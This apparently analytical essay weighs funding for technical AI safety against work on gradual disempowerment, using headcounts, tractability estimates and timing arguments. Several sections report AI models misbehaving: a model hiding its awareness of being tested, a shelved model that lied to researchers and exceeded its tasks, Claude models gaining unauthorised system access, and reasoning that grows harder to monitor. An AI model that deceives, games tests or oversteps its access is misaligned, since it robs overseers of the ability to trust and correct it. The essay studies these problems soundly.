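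The largest sum that might count as funding for work on accumulative risk comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. In October 2025 it committed $500 million over five years to work on democracy, labour, education, the arts and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year. Spending has started more slowly. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* reports a first round of just over $18 million in May 2026, including $3 million for an initiative on AI and civic life.

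### How many people work on each risk

Published headcounts differ mainly because they cover different kinds of work. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing risks from AI. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) counts only a few thousand who focus on the most important challenges. The organisation's career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000, and the number for many other AI risks, including AI-enabled power concentration, in the tens.

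The figure of 1,000 comes from McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. The number of people researching alignment and control is therefore probably closer to 600, unless McAleese missed many of them. One reader thought the survey had left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

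If about 600 people work on technical safety and 30 on gradual disempowerment, the split is roughly 95/5. The figure of 30 is a guess at what "tens" means. It might be too high, because 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment lists only four organisations where someone might do relevant research, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, is mainly a funder.

Funding has recently grown much faster than staff. McAleese's staff total rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, about 40% a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments are set to nearly triple in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the money cuts the value of the next dollar to a third of what it was, but a 40% increase in staff cuts the value of the next researcher only to about 71%. So if staffing is still growing at its earlier rate, a donor has more reason than a career-changer to look beyond technical safety. Coefficient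 Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

### What 80,000 Hours' ranking measures

80,000 Hours' career guide ranks loss of control of advanced AI first among the world's problems, almost tied with AI-enabled power concentration and engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment belongs to a second group of "emerging" issues, which 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes as more speculative but possibly critical as AI develops. The guide adds that the right person might do even more good by pioneering work on one of these issues than by joining an established field.

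80,000 Hours ranks problems by how far the effort they receive falls short of their share in an ideal "world portfolio", not by how dangerous they are. It says the list would have to change completely if everyone followed its advice. Because neglect already raises some problems in the ranking, a funder who starts from it and then adds a bonus for neglected areas counts neglect twice. The 2025 update suggests that AI-enabled power grabs might deserve even more consideration from people choosing careers than AI takeover, partly because so few people work on them.

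The ranking also isn't independent evidence that the current division of money is sensible. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder and one of its advisers, so the two could agree because they share assumptions.

### What counts as work on accumulative risk?

The main difficulty in measuring effort on accumulative risk is deciding what to include. A narrow count covers only work that assumes AI could replace human participation in the economy, government and culture. A broad count also covers labour policy, democratic reform and media regulation, which their supporters mostly took up for reasons unrelated to AI.

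The choice can reverse the advice to a donor. Suppose decisive-risk work receives $1 billion a year, which is the upper estimate for alignment and control in 80,000 Hours' guide. Keep the weights of 20 and 5 and logarithmic returns. Invented figures of $10 million for the narrow count and $10 billion for the broad one give these results:

| Work included | Annual spending | Good done by the next $1 million |
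|---|---|---|
| Decisive-risk work | $1 billion | 20/1,000 = 0.02 |
| Accumulative-risk work, narrow count | $10 million | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Narrow count plus Humanity AI | $110 million | 5/110 ≈ 0.045 |
| Accumulative-risk work, broad count | $10 billion | 5/10,000 = 0.0005 |

The next million spent on accumulative risk does 25 times as much good as the next million spent on decisive risk if the planner uses the narrow count, but only a fortieth as much if the planner uses the broad count. The planner's views about probability, stakes and tractability are the same in both cases.

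80,000 Hours faced the same problem when estimating spending on pandemics. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024, but most of that would do little against an engineered pandemic. Some of it pays for defences against anthrax, which can't spread from person to person. 80,000 Hours guesses that less than $100 million goes to the efforts that seem most effective in the worst cases. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by relevance and estimated $1–10 billion.

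The same method works for accumulative risk. In the example, the next dollar does equal good against either risk when accumulative-risk work receives the equivalent of $250 million. Deliberate work supplies $10 million of that, so the $10 billion of general work would have to do as much good as $240 million of deliberate work, or 2.4 cents' worth per dollar. The donor should fund decisive-risk work if a typical dollar spent on labour policy, elections or the press does more than that, and accumulative-risk work if it does less.

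The right discount probably depends on which gradual catastrophe the donor wants to prevent. Ordinary spending on honest elections and reliable news directly addresses the distrust behind Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, so much of it should count, and the broad count is closer to the truth. Gradual disempowerment, however, removes the power that many existing protections depend on. A union can threaten a strike only while the employer needs its members, and a larger union budget won't help much once AI can do their jobs. Courts and competition authorities might remain more effective, but probably not if the state stops needing its citizens. The narrow count is therefore closer to the truth for gradual disempowerment.

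If all media regulation counts as work on gradual risk, a fair comparison should also count ordinary cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness as work on decisive risk. Adding $10 billion of such work to the decisive total reduces the return on decisive-risk work from 0.02 to about 0.0018. That would still be higher than the return under the broad count of gradual-risk work, but by less than four to one instead of forty to one.

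### Is neglect a good reason to fund something?

Even an accurate count of the effort going into each risk matters only if returns diminish as a field grows, and in a new field they may rise at first. Researchers on gradual disempowerment have no agreed measure of human influence over an economy. Without one, it is hard to tell which policies preserve that influence, so the hundredth researcher might achieve more than the tenth if the measure has been developed by then. Neglect is also a poor guide to the value of joining an all-or-nothing project, such as the campaign for an international agreement. Critics of the neglectedness criterion add that an entrepreneur wouldn't normally avoid an industry just because other people had invested in it.

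An area may also have few researchers because it is hopeless. If researchers choose projects well within a field, they might also choose fields well, and then a large number of people working on a problem would be evidence that it is worth working on. 80,000 Hours agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that nobody has yet proposed a convincing way to prevent gradual disempowerment.

A risk can be neglected without anyone having judged it unpromising, because people compare fields much less carefully than projects within their own field. A machine learning researcher may have a good idea of which alignment project looks most promising without ever having considered political economy. Gradual disempowerment is also too new for many people to have worked on it and given up, at least under that name, since Kulveit and colleagues published their paper only in 2025. AI safety once looked just as odd.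 In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and within a decade more than a thousand people were working on AI safety. That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to forget the ideas that were rightly neglected.

If work on a risk seems hopeless, the estimate of its tractability should be lower. In the example, accumulative-risk work could be a twentieth as tractable as decisive-risk work and still be the better choice on the narrow count, because its advantage from neglect is 25 to 1. But that advantage assumes logarithmic returns from $10 million to $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that returns may diminish more slowly. It says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and it expects to keep turning down even good proposals. A funder may be too optimistic about its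 own field, but this is at least weak evidence that good projects haven't run out.

If η is 0.5, the advantage of accumulative-risk work shrinks from 25 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, and disappears if that work is less than 40% as tractable as decisive-risk work. With the same η, counting Humanity AI's $100 million a year would reverse the recommendation even if the two were equally tractable, because the next million dollars would do only about three-quarters as much good against accumulative risk as against decisive risk.

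## How much can work on each risk achieve?

By the narrow count of existing effort, the next dollar does 25 times as much good against accumulative risk as against decisive risk, but only if the two kinds of work are equally tractable. Decisive-risk researchers have several years of mixed results, while researchers on gradual disempowerment mostly have untried proposals.

### What alignment and interpretability research has delivered

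In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was hopeful that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. His company's interpretability team has since turned to more modest goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to aim at a full account of a model, by splitting its network into understandable parts and working out how they produce behaviour. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that should improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

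One of the more modest methods already works well enough to use. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe those numbers in ordinary language and a second copy to recover the numbers from the description. The closer the recovered numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

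They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors badly need to know this, because a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some researchers think the labs are giving up on full understanding too early. The field has long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, as in an image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of the apparent tangle in that model to its design and to weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at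 the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information called the research controversial in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers would still have to work out how to use readable neurons to catch a model that is planning something.

Researchers can often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. This is easier than monitoring its internals, but it is becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the work on internal monitoring therefore only makes up for this loss.

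Testing before release has had the most visible practical effect. OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI then confirmed that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). So tests can find at least some dangerous tendencies, and a company facing fierce competition will sometimes act on the results. The episode also suggests that OpenAI's methods for making models honest had not worked on its newest one.

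Anthropic has had similar trouble. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had removed the models' cyber safeguards for a test, and a configuration error gave them access to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier publications but had not managed to remove them.

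Well-defined engineering goals have gone better. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

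It is much harder to settle whether current models have hidden and dangerous goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that severe misalignment would have been noticed.

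The value of better tests depends on how companies respond to the results. Suppose tests catch half of all dangerous models, and companies hold back half of the models that fail. Together they stop a quarter of dangerous models. Improving the tests to catch 80% would raise the share stopped to 40%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If companies always held back models that failed, the same improvement would raise the share from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points. In this example, a law that made companies act on bad results would double the value of the research that improves the tests.

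### What specialists expect more money to buy

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists which technical research would benefit most from extra funding. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one of 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. These came top:

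| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Experts per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

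With so few ratings, one more expert's ratings could reorder the table. The respondents also mostly rated their own specialities, and 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable, as one would expect from people who chose to work on those areas.

The low scores may be more informative, since researchers have less reason to be pessimistic than optimistic about their own field. Experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were in security engineering, such as protecting the files that contain a model. Others involved understanding models deeply, the kind of work that Anthropic's team later made a lower priority. But $10 million is small by today's standards. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 16 times as large, so some of those areas may now be tractable.

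The survey's "tractability" also differs from the factor in the planner's formula, because it measures progress per $10 million rather than per percentage increase in effort. An area where the world spends only $5 million could score well on the survey simply because $10 million would triple its budget. As with 80,000 Hours' ranking, adding a bonus for neglected areas would count neglect twice.

The survey can't settle the comparison between the two risks because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social questions. Research on how AI systems interact with one another was the closest topic to accumulative risk, and it ranked consistently high.

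The Delphi panel considered both technical and social risks. Its experts expected cost-effective mitigation to cut the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by about 47% and the probability of a power-centralization catastrophe by about 39%. If those figures measured tractability, the planner's split would move only from 80/20 to 83/17. But they are weak evidence, because the panel's ranges overlap, nobody asked what the mitigation would cost, and the experts may have had quite different mitigations in mind.

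### Four groups of measures against gradual disempowerment

The proposals of Kulveit and colleagues fall into four groups.

| Aim | What would change | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | People could see how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs | Statistical agencies, AI companies and researchers |
| Limit AI's influence | Humans would have to approve critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue would support human participation | Legislatures and regulators, in many countries at once |
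| Strengthen human control | Voters could respond faster, and people could still understand their laws and institutions | Parliaments, courts and AI developers |
| Align whole systems | Economies and states would go on serving people they no longer needed | Researchers first, because nobody knows what to build |

Measurement is the easiest work to start. Besides the economic statistics already mentioned, Kulveit and colleagues want to know how much widely consumed culture AI produces, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. Some of the data exist. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team has published a study of what almost 81,000 Claude users want from AI and fear about it, and another of how independently AI agents work. To produce national figures, a statistical agency would need comparable data from every large AI company, which probably requires a law. A legislature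 that wants to cap AI's role in a sector has to be able to measure that role, though the figures alone won't preserve anyone's influence.

Limits would change more, but Kulveit and colleagues regard them mostly as stopgaps. A rule that keeps people in a process that AI could do better sacrifices some economic value, and the more it sacrifices, the harder firms will try to get around it. For example, a bank that must have a human approve every large loan can comply by hiring one person to click "approve" all day while the AI makes the decisions.

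Measures to strengthen human control are meant to make people better at steering, so that they need less protection from competition. Examples include faster, more representative voting and a requirement that AI explain its work in terms people can follow, so that a judge can still check a ruling that AI helped to draft. Governments can try these measures in one city or one court, but the trials would reveal little about whether politicians will still listen to voters whose taxes and labour the state no longer needs.

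The fourth aim has no plan yet. Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wants a state that is strong enough to restrain competition but too weak to dominate its citizens, and a mathematical theory of when such a state is stable. He expects this to be extremely difficult.

Douglas has also listed smaller research projects. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether property rights will last, and Douglas would have economists and historians study what makes them last instead of assuming that they will. Other projects would simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread, or work out which indicators should trigger which rules. He thinks such rules are doomed in the long run but very important in the short run. For many of the projects, he expects a bright and motivated undergraduate to make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours. He promised comments to the first ten people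 who sent him a one-page plan, and seven had done so by his last update.

Early research therefore takes few resources. But progress on a research question doesn't necessarily lower the risk, and the later steps involve many more people. Chin observes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen downstream of the AI companies, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Although OpenAI could shelve a model by itself, no single organisation can decide how quickly AI replaces workers across an economy.

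### Greenblatt's alternatives

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would remove all humans from power, but in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), which he wrote in about an hour and a half, he recommends three measures to people who worry about it.

The most original proposal would force AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. A company would still sell access to its model, but other firms could adapt it to serve their own customers faithfully, and would compete on how well they did so. Regulators have similarly required telephone companies to let rivals use their networks. To ensure compliance, the law could require AI companies to give copies of their models to secure third parties. Someone would still have to block uses such as designing bioweapons.

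The rule is easier to pass than most limits on AI because AI companies could earn roughly as much as before. It would also stop a handful of companies from deciding whose interests every AI adviser serves. One commenter objects that the companies would keep the main sources of their power, which are their profits and their lead in private models.

Greenblatt's second measure is an AI representative for every person, loyal to that person alone. It would invest their savings, argue for their interests, and warn them when voters were losing control of a government or shareholders were losing control of a company. AI companies would have to build the representatives, and somebody would have to pay to run them for people without an income. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if it came early enough.

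Jan Kulveit disagrees in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), because states and corporations will have AI too. He imagines a world where people hold 60% of the power to act, and corporations and states hold 20% each. If AI then doubles what people can do but multiplies what corporations and states can do by ten, the people's share falls to 23%, even though every person has become more capable. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help a little, but he wants institutions whose purpose is to keep citizens powerful.

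A commenter on Greenblatt's essay argues that until AI advisers are much better than human experts, a company's lawyers will use them more skilfully than an ordinary worker can. By the time skill in using them no longer matters, the worker may have nothing left to bargain with. Another commenter replies that powerful groups such as politicians and companies often want opposite things, and that some of them will need ordinary people as allies.

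Greenblatt's third measure is to make the public more aware of what AI can do, by being open about the technology and releasing new models often. Releases also narrow the gap between the AI companies use internally and the AI everyone else can use.

This conflicts with how companies are trying to reduce decisive risk. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can catch up. A company that keeps using a model internally while withholding it from the public protects people from misuse, but it also increases its own advantage over them. A funder who supports such pauses should count this as a drawback, though perhaps a small one if the pause lasts only months.

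Greenblatt gives low priority to tools that make human workers more productive, because firms already have strong incentives to build them and the tools may bring full automation closer. Douglas values them more because he thinks the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone is an especially good time to fix institutions, and he would like it to last longer. It is unclear how these tools would affect the length of that period, so they are a less promising option than the rule on retraining.

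### Would competition defeat any measure?

Many people who take gradual disempowerment seriously are pessimistic about stopping it. A researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, knows of no good solution. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI obeys its users and developers.

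A reader offered David Duvenaud a historical argument for pessimism about stopping gradual disempowerment, though the reader wasn't sure it was right. Even if a tiny group in 1990 had foreseen the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020, it seems unlikely that the group could have prevented them with a mediocre reputation and $100 million a year, the reader's estimate of the AI safety budget. People in 2020 couldn't fix these problems even though they saw them every day. Gradual disempowerment might be just as hard to stop, and fewer people believe in it so far.

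Duvenaud responded to the analogy indirectly. He said that work on the danger of AI suddenly turning on people was still underfunded, and that work on gradual disempowerment was much less ready to use more money. He also said the two fields may need different skills. If so, they compete more for donors than for researchers, and researchers can be divided between them differently from money.

Starting early helps more than the analogy suggests, though foresight alone isn't enough. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Social media grew under that law, and by 2020 some of the world's richest companies had an interest in keeping it. A group founded in 1990 could have influenced the text far more easily than one trying to change it in 2020. But it would have needed to know what to ask for, and people still disagree about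 whether a different law would have protected democracy.

People worried about AI are better placed in this respect because researchers can already study AI systems and the firms that use them, whereas nobody in 1990 could study Facebook. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a rule such as Greenblatt's would need to cover only those companies. Democratic backsliding, by contrast, happened in dozens of countries, for different reasons in each.

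Countries have also overcome competition before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, so staying out brought little advantage. But industry found affordable substitutes for the gases, whereas human workers will be an expensive substitute for AI, so a treaty that protected human jobs would need much stronger penalties.

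The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show that even fierce competitors will accept some losses for safety. But delaying a product for a few months costs far less than employing people for decades while rivals automate. Either company can also end its voluntary restraint when it likes. These cases suggest that competition leaves room for cheap or temporary measures, such as statistics, releases of information and the retraining rule, but they offer little evidence that it leaves room for permanent limits in a single country.

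The Delphi panel was more optimistic. Of the five risks it rated highest, competitive dynamics had the largest expected reduction, about 58%. However, the experts were asked to assume that governments and organisations would make an effort, and the pessimists doubt that rivals will.

### How large could the difference in tractability be?

Thomas Kwa argues that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, which puts rough limits on the disagreement. At the bottom of that range, a tenth of the typical level, doubling the effort solves only 1% of a problem in expectation. Work on gradual disempowerment would reach that level if doubling it brought a 1-in-50 chance of halving the danger. Someone could therefore accept most of the 1990 analogy and still place the work at the bottom of the range rather than below it.

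The table shows the running example at different levels of tractability, with weights of 20 and 5 and logarithmic returns. The last column uses the narrow count.

| Tractability of accumulative-risk work, relative to decisive-risk work | Best split of the whole budget | Good done by the next dollar, relative to decisive-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80/20 | 25 times |
| Half | 89/11 | 12.5 times |
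| A tenth | 98/2 | 2.5 times |
| A hundredth | 99.8/0.2 | A quarter |

The last row would require decisive-risk work to be at the very top of the range, where doubling resources almost solves the problem. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025, and the Astra tests and the Claude incidents came the year after. Research takes time, so the full effect of that money isn't visible yet, but we wouldn't expect these results if the problem were nearly solved. If decisive-risk work is closer to typical, accumulative-risk work can be at most about ten times less tractable and still fall within the range.

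It might fall outside the range, because Kwa makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, even though success would have brought certain fame, because nobody knew how to attack them. Aligning a whole civilisation may currently be such a problem, but measuring AI's role in the economy and making a law on retraining models clearly aren't.

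Kwa's assumption of logarithmic returns can fail too. His counterexample is clearing a heap of rubbish from a back garden, where each hour of work removes about the same amount however many people have already helped. Some work on each risk may also have constant returns, such as checking one power company after another for weaknesses. For that work, a funder should compare what each dollar achieves, without favouring work because it is neglected.

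The evidence favours decisive-risk work, since its researchers can already detect some dangerous behaviour and some companies will respond when they do. But these researchers haven't solved their central problem either, so a very large gap between the two kinds of work is hard to defend. Discounting accumulative-risk work by a factor of between two and ten seems reasonable, though nobody has measured the right figure. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar on the narrow count would still do more good against accumulative risk. At η = 0.5, where neglect favours accumulative-risk work by only 2.5 to 1, most discounts in that range would reverse the result.

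A funder should discount each project according to its own tractability, even if work on accumulative risk is less tractable on average. A $2 million effort to draft a retraining law and find legislators to sponsor it has a clear goal and a limited number of people to persuade. It may well be more tractable than a $2 million effort to understand a neural network completely.

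## Can work on the gradual danger wait?

Low tractability can be a reason to postpone work rather than abandon it. Research that makes no progress in 2026 may become much easier once people can see the problem and have better AI to help solve it. If so, a funder could spend today's money on decisive risk and leave the gradual danger to the people present when it arrives.

Tom Davidson makes the case for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It needs five premises, though he leaves the third implicit:

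1. People will see a gradual danger unfold, and will understand it far better then than they can now.
2. Once they see it, they will have strong reasons to act.
3. They will still have the means to act.
4. Capable AI will help them, so late work will achieve more than early work.
5. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup allows no such response. By the time it is obvious it may be too late, and whoever is behind it will resist.

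The fifth premise is convincing. A government can't wait until an automated army is being used in a coup to start a research programme on such armies. But this favours work on decisive risks only if a late response to the gradual danger would still work, which depends on the other four premises.

### Will people notice, and want to stop it?

The early stages of gradual disempowerment would probably look like success. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders, and politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections. The firm and the politicians gain power, and their rivals copy them. Trouble appears later, for example when a company's board overrules its AI and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Even that warning is ambiguous, because a board that follows excellent advice may still be in charge, like a client who listens to a good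 lawyer.

Better statistics won't remove the ambiguity. Suppose that in 2032 AI makes 60% of the major decisions in large companies. Jan Kulveit might call this a loss of control, but Davidson might call it progress, because he thinks people should hand many decisions to AI that really is aligned.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, suggest a partial remedy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). When each advance is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone accepts that something serious is happening, so they want people to agree on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Gradual disempowerment would need its own triggers, which might include a sharp fall in how often officials reject an AI's recommendation.

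People who notice the danger may still not want to stop it. Davidson expects the strongest reaction if everyone is about to lose everything, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. When he tries to build the opposing case, he imagines people in power who expect to go on living comfortably. They would lose only humanity's chance to make something worthwhile of the distant future, so they have little selfish reason to act. Some might accept a slightly higher risk of doom decades away in return for higher status now. David Krueger adds that people who do want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to share the gains.

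Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In 1992, governments signed a convention to limit it, and annual global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. The danger was slow and well documented, and many countries had strong reasons to act, but each also had reasons to let others go first.

### Will people still have the means?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt the third premise most. They expect AI to give states far more influence over what people believe, at the same time as states come to depend less on people's work. Citizens would then find it harder to organise when they most needed to.

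*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that people would also lose the power to withhold their work. In 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard made Poland's communist government accept an independent trade union, even though the government controlled the army and the press. If robots had built the ships, the government could have waited out the strike.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how governments might lose their ability to respond as well. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises at the expense of slow, invisible dangers. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from prevention. AI takes over more decisions because it is faster, and officials who no longer make decisions forget how. A simple equation describes the decline:

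next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Capacity here means people's ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and U is 1 if officials leave their capacity unused and 0 if they use it. A government that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity a year, or about half in four years. One that delegates half its decisions but has its staff keep practicing loses 4% a year, or half in about 17 years.

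Sahoo also simulates how long governments take to reach a point from which they can no longer realistically recover. With no countermeasures, it takes about 18 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions, together with rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, extend this to 25 years. Protected budgets for prevention extend it to 38 years.

These numbers aren't forecasts. Sahoo chose the two rates of decline from studies of outsourcing, skill loss and institutional memory. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can never grow, but real governments do rebuild it. The United States Army grew from fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to about 8 million in 1945.

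Comparing the countermeasures is more useful than comparing the dates. Formal channels for challenging AI need experts to use them, and those experts may have left by the time the channels are needed. A legislature can keep the experts employed by protecting their budgets, but it has to do so before the crises begin.

### Choices that become permanent

A late response also fails if an earlier decision can no longer be reversed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with loyal AI could do without soldiers and officials who might rebel, and could preserve a copy of the loyal system to make sure that its successors stay loyal. Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries partly because people can copy the text exactly, and AI would let a regime copy its officials as well.

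*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers whether advanced AI could keep many features of a society stable for millions or even trillions of years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives a rough estimate of how much is at stake soon. He expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

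Permanence is a reason to act early on a few decisions, such as who commands an automated army or what goes into the constitution of a global government. Most other steps towards gradual disempowerment would be easier to undo. A company can replace its software, and a city can rehire its planners. But some of the lasting decisions are coming soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

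### How long would "gradual" last?

The case for waiting assumes that a gradual danger leaves plenty of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a decade. At that pace, a loss of influence that would have taken 40 years could take four. A country that votes every four years would then have one election in which to react, instead of ten.

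Capable AI could draft a law in seconds, but terms of office, treaty negotiations and the training of human officials would still take years. Compressing 40 years into four is an extreme case, because it would take a tenfold speedup across the economy, and METR found that the pace of research at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Even a threefold speedup would leave only about 13 years, barely longer than some treaties take to negotiate and ratify.

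Davidson doubts that culture could change so quickly, because new ideas often win only when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that older people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch. The paper predicts a similar loss of influence for almost everyone.

### Which problems can aligned AI solve later?

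In its simple form, Davidson's fourth premise is that only alignment needs work today. The reasoning is that if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, but if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today helps only the patients who fall ill before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they reject waiting as a general rule, for three reasons.

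Some problems arise before AI is capable enough to solve them. People who want to seize power could do so with AI much less capable than superintelligence, and they would then control the more capable systems too. A human power grab is therefore probably an earlier danger than an AI takeover, because AI has an easier task if powerful humans are helping it.

Some opportunities also close early. Two countries racing to build superintelligence, each unsure of winning, might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. That gives them a reason to sign an agreement to share, but only until one of them wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the competitive pressures behind gradual disempowerment among the problems where such opportunities may close before superintelligence can help.

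Finally, work done now affects whether people get good AI advice later. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. An official who has never used an AI adviser may not trust it in an emergency. The adviser may also flatter its user, or help a politician stay in office at the public's expense, unless its developer has trained it not to. If only a few leaders have excellent advice, they may use it to keep everyone else weak.

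Much of the fourth premise holds despite these objections. Honest, widely available AI would probably make most research on gradual disempowerment faster and cheaper. Getting people to act on the results would be the difficult part, particularly if the best advice were to give up some of their own power.

### The general theory of timing

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord sets out the main reasons to work on a risk early and the main reasons to wait. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that people can't see a distant danger clearly enough to know which part of it will matter or which approach will work. Someone who spends a decade making one design of AI safe may find that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done far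 in advance is worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- **Setting direction.** A field that is heading the wrong way wastes less effort if somebody corrects it soon.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** A researcher who trains at 25 uses the training for longer than one who trains at 45.
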